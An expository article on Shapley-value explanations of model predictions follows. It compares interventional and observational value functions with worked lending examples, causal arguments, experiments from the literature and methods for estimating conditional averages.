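# Shapley Attributions and Causal Reasoning: The Choice of Value Function and How Accurate Explanations Mislead

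## What a Shapley attribution measures

A Shapley attribution splits one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, called features, such as income, age or blood pressure. The model is treated as a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns a number, such as a credit score or a probability of illness. Each feature's attribution is a number for how much it contributed to the prediction, measured from a baseline, usually the model's average output. If a lender's model gives applicants 600 points on average and gives one applicant 680, that applicant's attributions must add up to 80, though some may be negative.

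The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this method of splitting in 1953 as a way for players who cooperate in a game to divide what they win together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named its application to predictions SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and provided a way to estimate the values for any model, with open-source software to do it. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, describes Shapley values as a default tool for explaining predictions after the fact.

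Two programs can both compute Shapley values correctly for the same prediction of the same model, yet one can give a feature credit while the other gives it none. This happens because the game theory doesn't specify what the model's output should be when some features are "absent".

### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $M$ players and a value function $v$. For every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition, $v(S)$ is the amount its members can win without the others.

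To find a player's Shapley value, imagine the players joining one at a time. Each newcomer $i$ changes the winnings by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, where $S$ is whoever has joined already. The size of the change generally depends on the order of arrival, so average it over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by who came before $i$ gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

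The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede player $i$. With two players, player $i$ joins either first or second, and each case has weight ½.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the averaging with a model that multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1. If absent inputs are set to 0, adding either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the feature added second is credited with the full increase to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets ½. If the first feature is instead set to 1 when absent, the second feature gets all the credit because the output now depends only on whether the second is present, even though the model and the prediction are unchanged.

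Textbooks usually justify the formula by four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to everything there is to divide, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games merge into one, so that each coalition wins the sum of its winnings in both, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the separate games.

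Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies all of them. (His own list had three axioms, with efficiency worded to cover dummy players too, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry.) The proof starts with a game that pays 1 if everyone in some group $T$ takes part and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside $T$ nothing, and symmetry with efficiency forces an equal split inside $T$. Every other game is a sum of multiples of such games, so additivity determines its attributions too.

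Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from properties stated in terms of model predictions. The main property they added is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, no matter which other features are present.

The four axioms are conditions on $v$, and the model $f$ does not appear in any of them, so these results are not guarantees about the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses a case that looks like a violation of symmetry. A model adds two independent features, $f = x_1 + x_2$, and both equal 2 in the input. Suppose the first feature averages 1.9 in the population and the second averages 1.1. If averages stand in for absent features, the first feature gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.9. The model is symmetric,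 but the game is not, because moving the first feature from its average to 2 raises the output much less. The uniqueness theorem therefore gives a unique attribution only for a given $v$, and for a machine-learning model somebody has to choose $v$.

### Standing in for an absent feature

A Shapley attribution treats a prediction as a game in which the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The full coalition $N$ contains every feature, so its value is the actual prediction, $v(N) = f(x)$. Smaller coalitions are harder to value because most models cannot return an output when an input is missing. For example, a lending model that takes income and education needs a number for both.

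*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) breaks this kind of explanation into three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine (such as its output or its error), and how to summarise the results as scores. The Shapley formula is used for the third and does not determine how features are removed.

One way to remove features is to train a new model on every subset of them. With 20 features, that means more than a million models, and the explanation then describes all of them rather than the one in use. Another way is to replace the removed features with fixed values, such as zero or the population average. The main dispute is between two ways of averaging the model's output over many possible replacement values.

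The interventional value function sets the known features as model inputs and draws the rest from their usual joint distribution, ignoring the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for this applicant's values on the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features of a randomly drawn person. The observational value function draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones:

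$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the difference with a table of data, one row per case. The interventional version overwrites the known columns in every row with the applicant's values, then averages the model's output over the altered rows. The observational version averages the model's output over only the rows that already match the applicant on the known columns. With continuous features, hardly any row matches exactly, so in practice the observational version requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. The interventional version can produce unrealistic combinations, such as an age of fifteen with a driving licence.

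The two rules agree when the features are independent, but their results generally differ when the features are correlated. The literature also calls the interventional version "marginal" and the observational one "conditional", and these extra names have added to the confusion, as has SHAP's history. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value function, but because it was hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independent features, which amounts to computing the interventional one. According to Gnasso, recent releases of widely used implementations such as TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, default to the interventional version, and the choice between the two remains unsettled.

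### A lending score, worked through

Suppose a lender's model takes income and education as inputs, both standardised so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The score equals income, and education has a coefficient of zero. Income and education correlate at 0.8 across applicants. One applicant is one standard deviation above average on both.

This applicant's score is 1 and the average score is 0, so there is exactly 1 to divide. With two features there are four coalitions:

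| Known features | Interventional value | Observational value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Education only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. On the interventional rule, the calculation sets education to 1 and draws income from the whole population as if nothing were known about it, so the average score stays at 0. On the observational rule, it averages over people who actually have that much education. They earn more than average, by 0.8 standard deviations, and their scores are higher to match. (Correlation alone does not quite fix that number. It also takes a straight-line relationship between the two features, as there is when they are jointly normal.)

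The rest is averaging over the two orders. Interventionally:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_{\text{education}} = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

Observationally:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_{\text{education}} = \tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4$$

Education's attribution of 0.4 comes entirely from the ordering in which it is added before income. Education alone is enough to predict a good score, but it adds no information about the score once income is known.

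The same steps work for any linear model of two standardised features, $f = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, with correlation $\rho$. Rozenfeld gives the observational values as

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1)$$

The interventional values are the leading terms, $\beta_1 x_1$ and $\beta_2 x_2$. The terms in $\rho$ move credit between the features without changing the total. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the interventional value for a linear model with any number of features as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean $\mu_i$.

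How much credit moves depends on the correlation. At $\rho = 0$, education gets no credit under either rule. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the observational rule approaches an equal split for this applicant, although the model still does not use education. Janzing and colleagues consider the extreme case of two yes-or-no features that always agree and a model that returns the first. The observational rule gives the unused feature half of the gap between the prediction and the average.

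The oddity is clearer for an applicant whose income is average and whose education is one standard deviation above average. The score is 0, the same as the baseline, and both interventional attributions are 0. The observational attributions are +0.4 for education and −0.4 for income. These make sense as a description of expectations, since the applicant's education predicts a higher score than their income produces. But a reader who takes them as a description of the lender's formula will wrongly conclude that an average income counts against applicants.

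### Correlation, causation and the do-operator

Neither calculation used information about why income and education go together. The figure of 0.8 fits two explanations equally well: either education raises income, or wealthy parents provide both the schooling and the job contacts while education has no effect on pay. In the second case, parental wealth is a confounder, a common cause that creates an association between two things even though neither causes the other.

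More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two worlds. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases contains no information about whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. He writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", and observational data cannot test that assumption.

Pearl writes such claims in a notation that ordinary probability lacks. He describes the world by a set of equations, one for each variable, each computing that variable from its causes. The expression $do(X = x)$ means deleting the equation for $X$, fixing $X$ at $x$, and leaving the other equations unchanged. Conditioning on a value picks out the cases where it occurred, whereas the do-operator represents making it occur. For example, seeing that a patient has no fever is evidence that there is no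 infection, but removing the fever with a drug, which is a case of $do$, leaves the infection as it was, because infection causes fever and not the other way round. In the lending example, the effect of $do(\text{education} = 1)$ on income depends on which of the two worlds is the real one.

The term "interventional value function" comes from this notation, and the borrowing is a frequent source of confusion. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person from the inputs that go into the algorithm. Normally the two coincide. But one can overwrite an input without touching the person, and when one does, the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution. Overwriting the inputs in $S$ gives

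$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

which is exactly the interventional value function. The only causal knowledge this takes is that a program's inputs cause its output. The intervention happens inside the computer.

The online chapter *Shapley Explanations* illustrates the gap with two questions about a model that predicts default from loan amount, income and savings balance. An applicant might ask what would happen if they resubmitted the form with a higher income written on it, or if they actually earned more. If the applicant always saves a fixed part of their income, a real raise also changes the savings balance, so the two questions can have different answers. The interventional value function corresponds to the question about the form. A value function for the question about the raise needs a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows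 run from causes to effects, and different arrows can give different answers in the lending example.

### Three questions, and two ways to be accurate

A person might want to know at least three things about education and this lender: what the model computes, what the data show, and what causes people to repay. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate questions like these in *Null importance* by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant to each.

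A feature is irrelevant to the model's computation if changing it while holding the others fixed never changes the output. Education is irrelevant in this sense.

In terms of the data, irrelevance means statistical independence, and a claim of independence must specify which variable the feature is independent of and which variables are conditioned on. Education correlates with the score at 0.8, so the two are not independent. They are trivially independent given income, because the score is income. The example does not include enough information to determine whether education is associated with repayment.

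A feature is causally irrelevant if setting it to different values in the world would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged. Both value functions average the model's output $f$ and do not contain the outcome, so records of who repaid affect the calculation only through what the model learned in training.

Raskutti and colleagues show that these notions of irrelevance coincide under some conditions but not others, and they use fairness rules as an example of where the difference matters. Demographic parity requires a prediction to be statistically independent of a protected attribute. If education were protected, the lender's score would fail demographic parity, even though the formula never uses education.

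"Accurate" has two senses when applied to an attribution. In one sense, an attribution is accurate if it equals the number its definition prescribes. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it is correct about what the model computes, which is this kind of accuracy applied to the interventional definition. An exact calculation needs a value for every coalition, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, software generally has to sample or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. Accuracy in this sense also depends on which definition is the target. A program that returns 1 for income and 0 for education is exactly right if the target was the interventional value, and wrong by 0.4 on each feature if the target was the observational one. For this reason, *Shapley Explanations* treats the common estimation methods as computing different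 quantities, instead of ranking them as better and worse approximations to a single one.

In the other sense, an attribution is accurate if it helps answer the reader's question. An applicant wondering whether to list an extra diploma on the form can rely on education's interventional value of 0, because listing it will not change the score. The same 0 would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the score tends to be higher for educated people, and the 0.4 would be more informative. Neither number helps an applicant decide whether to go back to college to become better able to repay a loan.

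## The case for interventional values

In the lending example, the score equals income and does not use education. Someone who wants to know how the score is computed would therefore expect education to get no credit, and of the two rules only the interventional one gives that result. Janzing and colleagues argue that asking which inputs are responsible for an output is a causal question, and that under causal theory the right value function is the interventional one. They think the observational version rests on a mistake about what dropping a feature means, and that the paper that introduced SHAP contains this mistake.

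### Inputs as causes of the output

Their argument starts with an ordinary causal problem that has no machine learning in it. Suppose a hidden cause $Z$ affects three quantities $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, all of which affect an outcome $Y$. Someone wants to know the average of $Y$ if they set $X_1$ to $x_1$ by hand. Looking up the cases where $X_1$ happens to equal $x_1$ gives the wrong answer, because those cases also tend to have unusual values of $Z$, and so unusual values of $X_2$ and $X_3$. The right answer is

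$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\, dx_2\, dx_3$$

The density in this formula is $p(x_2, x_3)$. Replacing it with $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$ would give the ordinary conditional expectation, which includes the influence of $Z$. Setting $X_1$ by intervention removes its dependence on $X_2$ and $X_3$, but they remain correlated with each other because the formula uses their joint density.

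Janzing and colleagues apply this to a prediction program, where the input fields replace $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ and the output replaces $Y$. Overwriting a field without changing the applicant likewise removes the field's dependence on the others, and the average output that results is the interventional value function.

The derivation does not depend on how the true features relate to one another, so the rule needs no causal graph. For the same reason, "causal" has a much narrower meaning here than it usually does. Janzing and colleagues state in a footnote that $Y$ is the output of the system and "not a property of the external world", and they point out that the real attribute a model predicts may itself be a cause of the features. For example, a model might estimate the probability of infection from a patient's temperature. The infection causes the temperature in the patient, while the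 temperature reading causes the model's output. The interventional attribution describes only the reading's effect on the output.

The derivation is hard to dispute. If the goal is to measure how overwriting some inputs changes the output, the unconditional average is correct and the conditional average is not. But the derivation cannot show that this should be the goal, so defenders of interventional values argue for it mostly with cases where the observational rule produces attributions that look absurd as descriptions of a model.

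### Features the model does not use

The simplest example is a model that returns the first of two yes-or-no features that always agree. If each feature equals 1 half the time and both are 1 in the input, the prediction exceeds its average by ½. The observational rule splits this ½ equally, so the second feature gets ¼ even though the model ignores it. The interventional rule gives the full ½ to the first feature.

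A feature can have a nonzero observational value even if the model does not depend on it. Sundararajan and Najmi had already made this point in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), as Janzing and colleagues acknowledge. Because Shapley's dummy axiom constrains only the value function, Sundararajan and Najmi state a dummy requirement for the model itself: a feature should get zero if changing it never changes $f$, whatever the values of the other features. Observational values can fail this requirement, but interventional values always meet it, because overwriting an unused input cannot change any average of the output.

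Sundararajan and Najmi's practical concern is fairness. An organisation can exclude a feature from its model, yet the explanation can still attribute a sizeable contribution to it. *The Explanation Game* likewise objects that SHAP's formulation can give substantial credit to features with no role in the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tested this on real data, with ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients and a linear model predicting how the disease would progress over a year. They fitted the model with Lasso, which set every coefficient to zero except those for body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. Observational values still gave credit to the other seven features. Part of this result comes from how they estimated the conditional averages, which was to average over training rows that match the patient exactly. If every value a patient has is unique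 in the data, the only matching row is the patient's own, so whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets the whole gap between prediction and average, and all ten features end up with equal credit. They note that a tiny amount of added noise would have produced this equal split for everyone. Better estimates would remove this effect, but observational values would still credit unused features that correlate with used ones. The two-feature example is stronger evidence because its probabilities are known exactly rather than estimated.

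Another of their examples shows that observational credit depends on which features are included as players. Suppose a model computes $y^2$. In nearly all cases $x = 1$ and $y$ is equally often 1 or 2, but a very rare case has $x = y = 5$. For the rare case the prediction is 25 and the average is 2.5, leaving 22.5 to divide. If $y$ is the only player, it gets all 22.5. If $x$ is also a player, each gets 11.25, even though the model does not use $x$, because either value alone is enough to identify the rare case.

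Sundararajan and Najmi present this example as a failure of linearity, since $y$ gets 13.25 in the model $y^2 + x$ rather than 22.5 from $y^2$ plus nothing from $x$. That label seems wrong, because linearity holds when both features are players throughout. In that case $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25. The discrepancy comes from changing the list of players. Interventional values avoid it, because adding an unused feature to the list doesn't change the other features' credit.

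The method Sundararajan and Najmi favour fills in absent features from a single case, called a baseline. It satisfies the dummy property, and the baseline can be chosen to suit the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other unchangeable features, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant could change. Averaging these attributions over baselines drawn at random from the data gives exactly the interventional values, which therefore also satisfy the dummy property.

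The idea is older than SHAP. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick described a moving company whose hiring program uses gender and weight-lifting ability as inputs. The two correlate with each other and with being hired, but which one the program uses matters a great deal under discrimination law. The program approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, the number approved stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. For sets of features, they redraw the whole set jointly from the data and average over orders with the Shapley formula. Their game removes features where SHAP adds them, but averaging over every order gives the same attributions as interventional values. Janzing and colleagues write that this earlier work contains all their own ideas, at least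 implicitly.

Datta and colleagues also trained four kinds of classifier on census data and on a youth survey, once with gender as an input and once without. For logistic regression on the census data, removing gender lowered their influence measure from 0.036 to 0, as its definition guarantees. The correlation between gender and the prediction only fell from 0.218 to 0.215, so one could not tell from the correlation whether the classifier used gender. Zero influence for gender does not rule out discrimination, though. In their census classifier, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap in predictions between men and women.

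### The tests on linear models

Janzing and colleagues wanted to compare the two rules numerically, which requires a model whose correct attributions are known beforehand. They chose linear models, because the gap between prediction and average splits into one term per feature:

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

They took each term as that feature's true contribution and counted any difference from it as error.

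In the simulations, the features followed a joint normal distribution with randomly chosen correlations. Each of 1,000 runs drew new coefficients and a new input. One version had three features, one with a coefficient of zero, and another had ten features, three with coefficients of zero. The real data were 10,299 smartphone recordings of people's movements, with 561 features each. These features correlate because the person's activity affects all of them. Each run picked four features at random, fitted a linear model predicting one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a randomly chosen recording. The model's accuracy did not matter because the experiment needed only its coefficients.

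In the reported experiment, interventional values come closer to the true contributions, and they are especially precise for features whose coefficient is zero. This result was almost inevitable, because the true contribution, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, is itself the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, while the other method estimates a different quantity. The interventional method's only error comes from estimating each feature's average. With 1,000 samples, that error is about 3% of a standard deviation, multiplied by the coefficient, so it is zero when the coefficient is zero.

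The experiments measure how much the two definitions differ when features are correlated, though the smartphone results also include some error from estimating conditional distributions. They support the interventional definition only if the reader already accepts the term-by-term split as the truth. That is reasonable if the question is how the formula produces the score, but someone asking what an applicant's education reveals about their score has no reason to accept it.

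### SHAP's definition and SHAP's software

Lundberg and Lee defined their values observationally, but to simplify the computation they assumed that features are independent, which made the calculation interventional. As a further simplification, they treated the model as linear, so that its output for the average inputs could replace the average of its outputs. Janzing and colleagues argue that the unconditional average was correct and that only the theory around it was wrong.

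Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took the definition as the target and warned that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations" even for a linear model. They therefore extended Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimation method, to handle dependent features. This extension is one of the improvements that Janzing and colleagues call flawed. The same output from the original Kernel SHAP can thus be correct under one paper's definition and badly wrong under the other's.

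Software for computing Shapley attributions mostly uses interventional values. Kernel SHAP simulates a missing feature by substituting that feature's values from a background dataset. For linear models, SHAP's documentation describes both interventional and conditional values, using the terms "true to the model" and "true to the data" that Chen and colleagues introduced. Users choose between them through the object that fills in hidden features.

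Janzing and colleagues noted that SHAP's tree explainer had changed in line with their argument, and its current documentation cites them for handling dependence by "the rules dictated by causal inference". But since version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025, the explainer computes interventional values by default only if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise it uses a path-dependent method. At a split on a known feature, this method follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. Sundararajan and Najmi report that, according to an email from Lundberg, the method assumes that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

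Path-dependent values are neither interventional nor fully observational. The weights below a split come only from the rows that reached it, so they keep only the dependence between features that the tree's splits capture. A feature that no tree splits on still gets zero, since knowing its value doesn't change the calculation. Gnasso's remark that current implementations default to interventional values thus holds for SHAP's tree explainer only when the user provides background data. Two analysts with the same model and software version can get different attributions if only one of them provides background data.

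Researchers have not agreed on which value function to use. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, use the interventional value function and write it with the do-operator. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows the 2017 definition, calls the observational version standard, and does not pursue the interventional one.

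### Does conditioning assume causation?

Rozenfeld makes the stronger argument that observational values assume causation from correlation, in both directions at once. He considers two features, A and B, and uses causal Shapley values, a variant that takes a causal graph into account. If A influences B, he notes, the causal values are the credits from the single order in which A is added before B. If B influences A, they are the credits from the opposite order. Averaging the two sets gives exactly the observational Shapley values.

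The lending example has these credits:

| Order of arrival | Observational: income | Observational: education | Interventional: income | Interventional: education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Education first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Rozenfeld reads the 0.6 and 0.4 as mixing a world where income drives education with a world where education drives income. He explains that conditioning on education shifts the distribution of income as if education caused income, and conditioning on income likewise shifts the distribution of education. Both shifts occur even if education and income are connected only through parental wealth.

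The averaging step is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Shapley value is by definition an average over orders of arrival. With two features, the identity holds for any value function, so it also holds for the interventional columns of the table, and nobody would conclude that interventional values assume causation in both directions. The averaging comes from the symmetry axiom. Lundberg and Lee had argued that symmetry was redundant given their other properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample in which three inputs, all equal to 1, are multiplied together and credit is assigned in one fixed order. The last input gets all the credit, and the other properties still hold. Symmetry is needed to rule this out, and it has nothing to do with the direction of causation.

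The substantive part of the argument links a single order of the features to a causal graph. Education alone has an observational value of 0.8. If education raises income and no hidden cause affects both, then 0.8 is also how much the average score would rise if people were given that much education. If instead income affects education, or parental wealth affects both, people with that education still score 0.8 above average, but giving people more education would not raise scores. For a model that uses both features, interpreting every observational value as the effect of a real change would require arrows in both directions between them, which a standard causal graph does not allow.

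Rozenfeld says the conclusion extends to any number of features. A more charitable version of his reading also extends to any number. Each order of arrival corresponds to a world in which earlier features may influence later ones and no hidden cause connects them, and the observational attribution averages over all such worlds. Someone who doesn't know which way the causes run could defend this average as a hedge, though an odd one, because it gives no weight to worlds with a hidden common cause, which are very plausible in lending.

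None of this applies to a reader who treats observational values as statements about information. In every one of these worlds, people with this applicant's education have scores 0.8 above average, and that statement requires no causal assumption. Rozenfeld's objection depends on his further premise that "explainability is about causality", the same premise that the derivation by Janzing and colleagues left unproved.

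He concedes that overwriting inputs can produce off-data inputs, combinations of values that hardly occur in the data, where the model has to extrapolate. He regards this as a practical problem that better data or models can partly fix, and so as less serious than the fault in conditioning, which he considers one of principle. That ranking, too, holds only for someone who wants the attribution to describe causes.

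## The case for observational values

Rozenfeld treats off-data inputs as a practical nuisance. For the defenders of observational values they are the main reason to give up the interventional rule, since an attribution that depends on how a model treats impossible people is a poor account of how it treats real ones. Aas and colleagues designed their estimators on this view, and Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argued for it at greater length. (The "data manifold" is the region of input space where real cases lie.)

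### Inputs that cannot occur

Suppose an insurer's model uses a customer's age and whether they hold a driving licence, and someone wants to explain its prediction for a 14-year-old without a licence. To value the coalition that contains only age, the interventional rule sets age to 14, draws licence status from the whole population, and averages the model's outputs. If 80% of the people in the data hold a licence, 80% of the inputs in that average are 14-year-olds with a driving licence. The insurer has never had such a customer, so training did not push the model's output for them towards any particular value, and no accuracy test covered them.

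How much harm this does depends on the model. A linear model has the same coefficients everywhere, so its outputs for strange inputs follow from its outputs for ordinary ones. The lending score equals income whatever the education field contains, so pairing a low income with a doctorate does no harm. Neural networks and tree ensembles have no such constraint, and their outputs away from the data can be almost anything. Frye and colleagues call this the "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid interventional values. In their example, keeping some pixels of one handwritten digit and filling in the rest from another often produces an image that looks like no digit. Their network made sensible predictions on these images only when the coalition contained most of the original pixels.

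They also ran an experiment on 10,000 synthetic points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based anomaly detector, separated the two groups perfectly. An outlier stands out because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so a correct explanation should give those five the largest attributions. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, while observational values failed far less often. The splicing caused the interventional failures by mixing readings of 0 with readings of 1, which created artificial outliers that the forest then flagged.

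This is better evidence than most in the dispute because the correct answer depends on how the data were generated, not on either definition. But it only addresses why a point is unusual among real points. Someone who wanted to know how the forest reacts to overwritten inputs would have to accept the interventional answer, including the outliers that overwriting creates.

Explanations that depend on a model's off-data behaviour can also be manipulated, because whoever controls the model can change that behaviour without changing the predictions that real people receive. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that observational values are not fully immune either.

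### What conditioning measures

Aas and colleagues support Lundberg and Lee's definition by noting that, of all the guesses at a model's output that use only the known features, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error. The observational $v(S)$ is therefore the best guess, by this measure, for someone who knows only the features in $S$. A feature's attribution is the average change in that guess when its value is learned, taken over the orders in which the features could be learned.

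On this reading, a feature the model does not use can still get credit. Learning the applicant's education moves the best guess at the lending score from 0 to 0.8, so education adds something to a coalition and the dummy axiom does not rule out crediting it.

Frye and colleagues go further and argue that a model's formula can mislead. When a few hidden quantities generate many features, the features obey constraints, and one can use these constraints to rewrite the formula without changing any real prediction. Suppose income and education were always equal and averaged 0. Then "score = income", "score = education" and "score = half of each" would give every applicant the same score. For an applicant with both at 1, interventional values would credit income and education with 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½, depending on which formula the programmer wrote. Observational values would be ½ and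 ½ for all three. This is an advantage if one wants to know about the scores people get, and a drawback if one wants to know about the formula.

Observational attributions reflect the data more closely as the model improves. If the model's predicted probability equals the true probability, the observational value function is $v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the outcome given the known features. The attributions then describe how informative each feature is about the outcome.

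Frye and colleagues used survey answers about drug use to test whether observational values reproduce the effect of retraining a model without some of its features. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the original forest's observational values averaged over people, which took far less work to compute. The agreement is not evidence about causes, because having tried mushrooms may predict LSD use without leading to it.

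### Credit as a sign of a proxy

A lender can remove sex from its model's inputs but keep occupation and working hours, which together may predict sex well. Sex then has an interventional value of zero by definition. An analyst using the observational rule can still include sex as a player if it was recorded. Sex will receive credit if knowing it changes an applicant's expected score. This credit is useful to someone looking for a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one, although defenders of interventional values call it absurd to credit a feature the model does not use.

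Frye and colleagues showed the difference using records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with 85% accuracy. Then they trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only a person's recorded sex was altered. The second network was as accurate as the first and made the same prediction for more than 98.5% of people, but its average interventional value for sex was zero. The observational values of the two networks were similar.

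The attribution of zero correctly showed that the model did not use sex directly. As with Datta and colleagues' classifiers, however, it was not evidence that men and women got the same predictions.

Observational credit is a limited proxy detector, though, because it cannot show whether a model reconstructs sex from other fields or uses a legitimate feature on which men and women happen to differ. Its size is also hard to interpret. In the lending example, people with this applicant's education score 0.8 above average, but Shapley averaging reduces that to 0.4. An analyst who only wants to know whether scores differ between men and women can compare the two average scores, which are the observational $v$ for the coalition containing sex alone, without computing Shapley values. The attribution is more useful when there are many features and nobody knows which ones to compare.

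### Estimating the conditional averages

The case for observational values assumes that we can compute the averages. The interventional rule requires only rows of data to sample from, but the observational rule requires a conditional distribution for every coalition. Aas and colleagues proposed several ways to estimate these distributions.

The simplest method assumes that the features are jointly normal. A standard formula then gives every conditional distribution from the means and covariances in the training data. In the lending example, income given an education of 1 is normal with mean 0.8 and variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The software draws incomes from that distribution and averages the model's outputs.

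A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption of normality. It keeps each feature's distribution, however skewed, and uses the normal distribution only to model the dependence between features. The software converts each value to its percentile and then to the matching point on a normal curve, samples the missing features given the known ones, and converts the samples back to the original scale.

The empirical estimator assumes no particular shape. It measures how far each training row lies from the case on the known features, and gives the row a weight

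$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance, adjusted for the features' scales and correlations. It then puts the known values into the nearby rows and takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how near counts as near. A small one relies on a handful of rows and gives noisy results. As $\sigma$ grows, the weights become equal and the estimate turns into the interventional value. A setting that looks like a technical detail can thus move the answer from one definition to the other.

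Few rows are close on many features at once, so Aas and colleagues also tried combining methods, using the empirical method for coalitions of at most three features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones. In a simulation with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, the average error per attribution was 0.199 for the best combination, 0.307 for the empirical method alone, 0.377 for the Gaussian method and 0.526 for the copula. The original Kernel SHAP had an error of 1.182, and TreeSHAP had nearly the same error, 1.181, although it supposedly handles some dependence.

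Those last two figures need the same caution as the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, except that Aas and colleagues took the observational value as the truth. Most of Kernel SHAP's "error" is therefore the difference between two definitions. The comparison among the observational estimators is more informative because they all estimate the same quantity.

That distance can be large enough to reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues fitted a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the combined method attributed the largest increase in predicted risk to one group of features, while Kernel SHAP attributed the largest decrease to the same group. The true conditional distributions are unknown, and Aas and colleagues trust the combined method's result because the method performed well in simulations.

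Frye and colleagues replaced these statistical methods with neural networks in two ways. In the first, they trained a network to generate plausible values for the unknown features from the known ones. In the second, they trained a single network to predict the model's output directly from any subset of features, without modeling the distribution. This works because the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional average.

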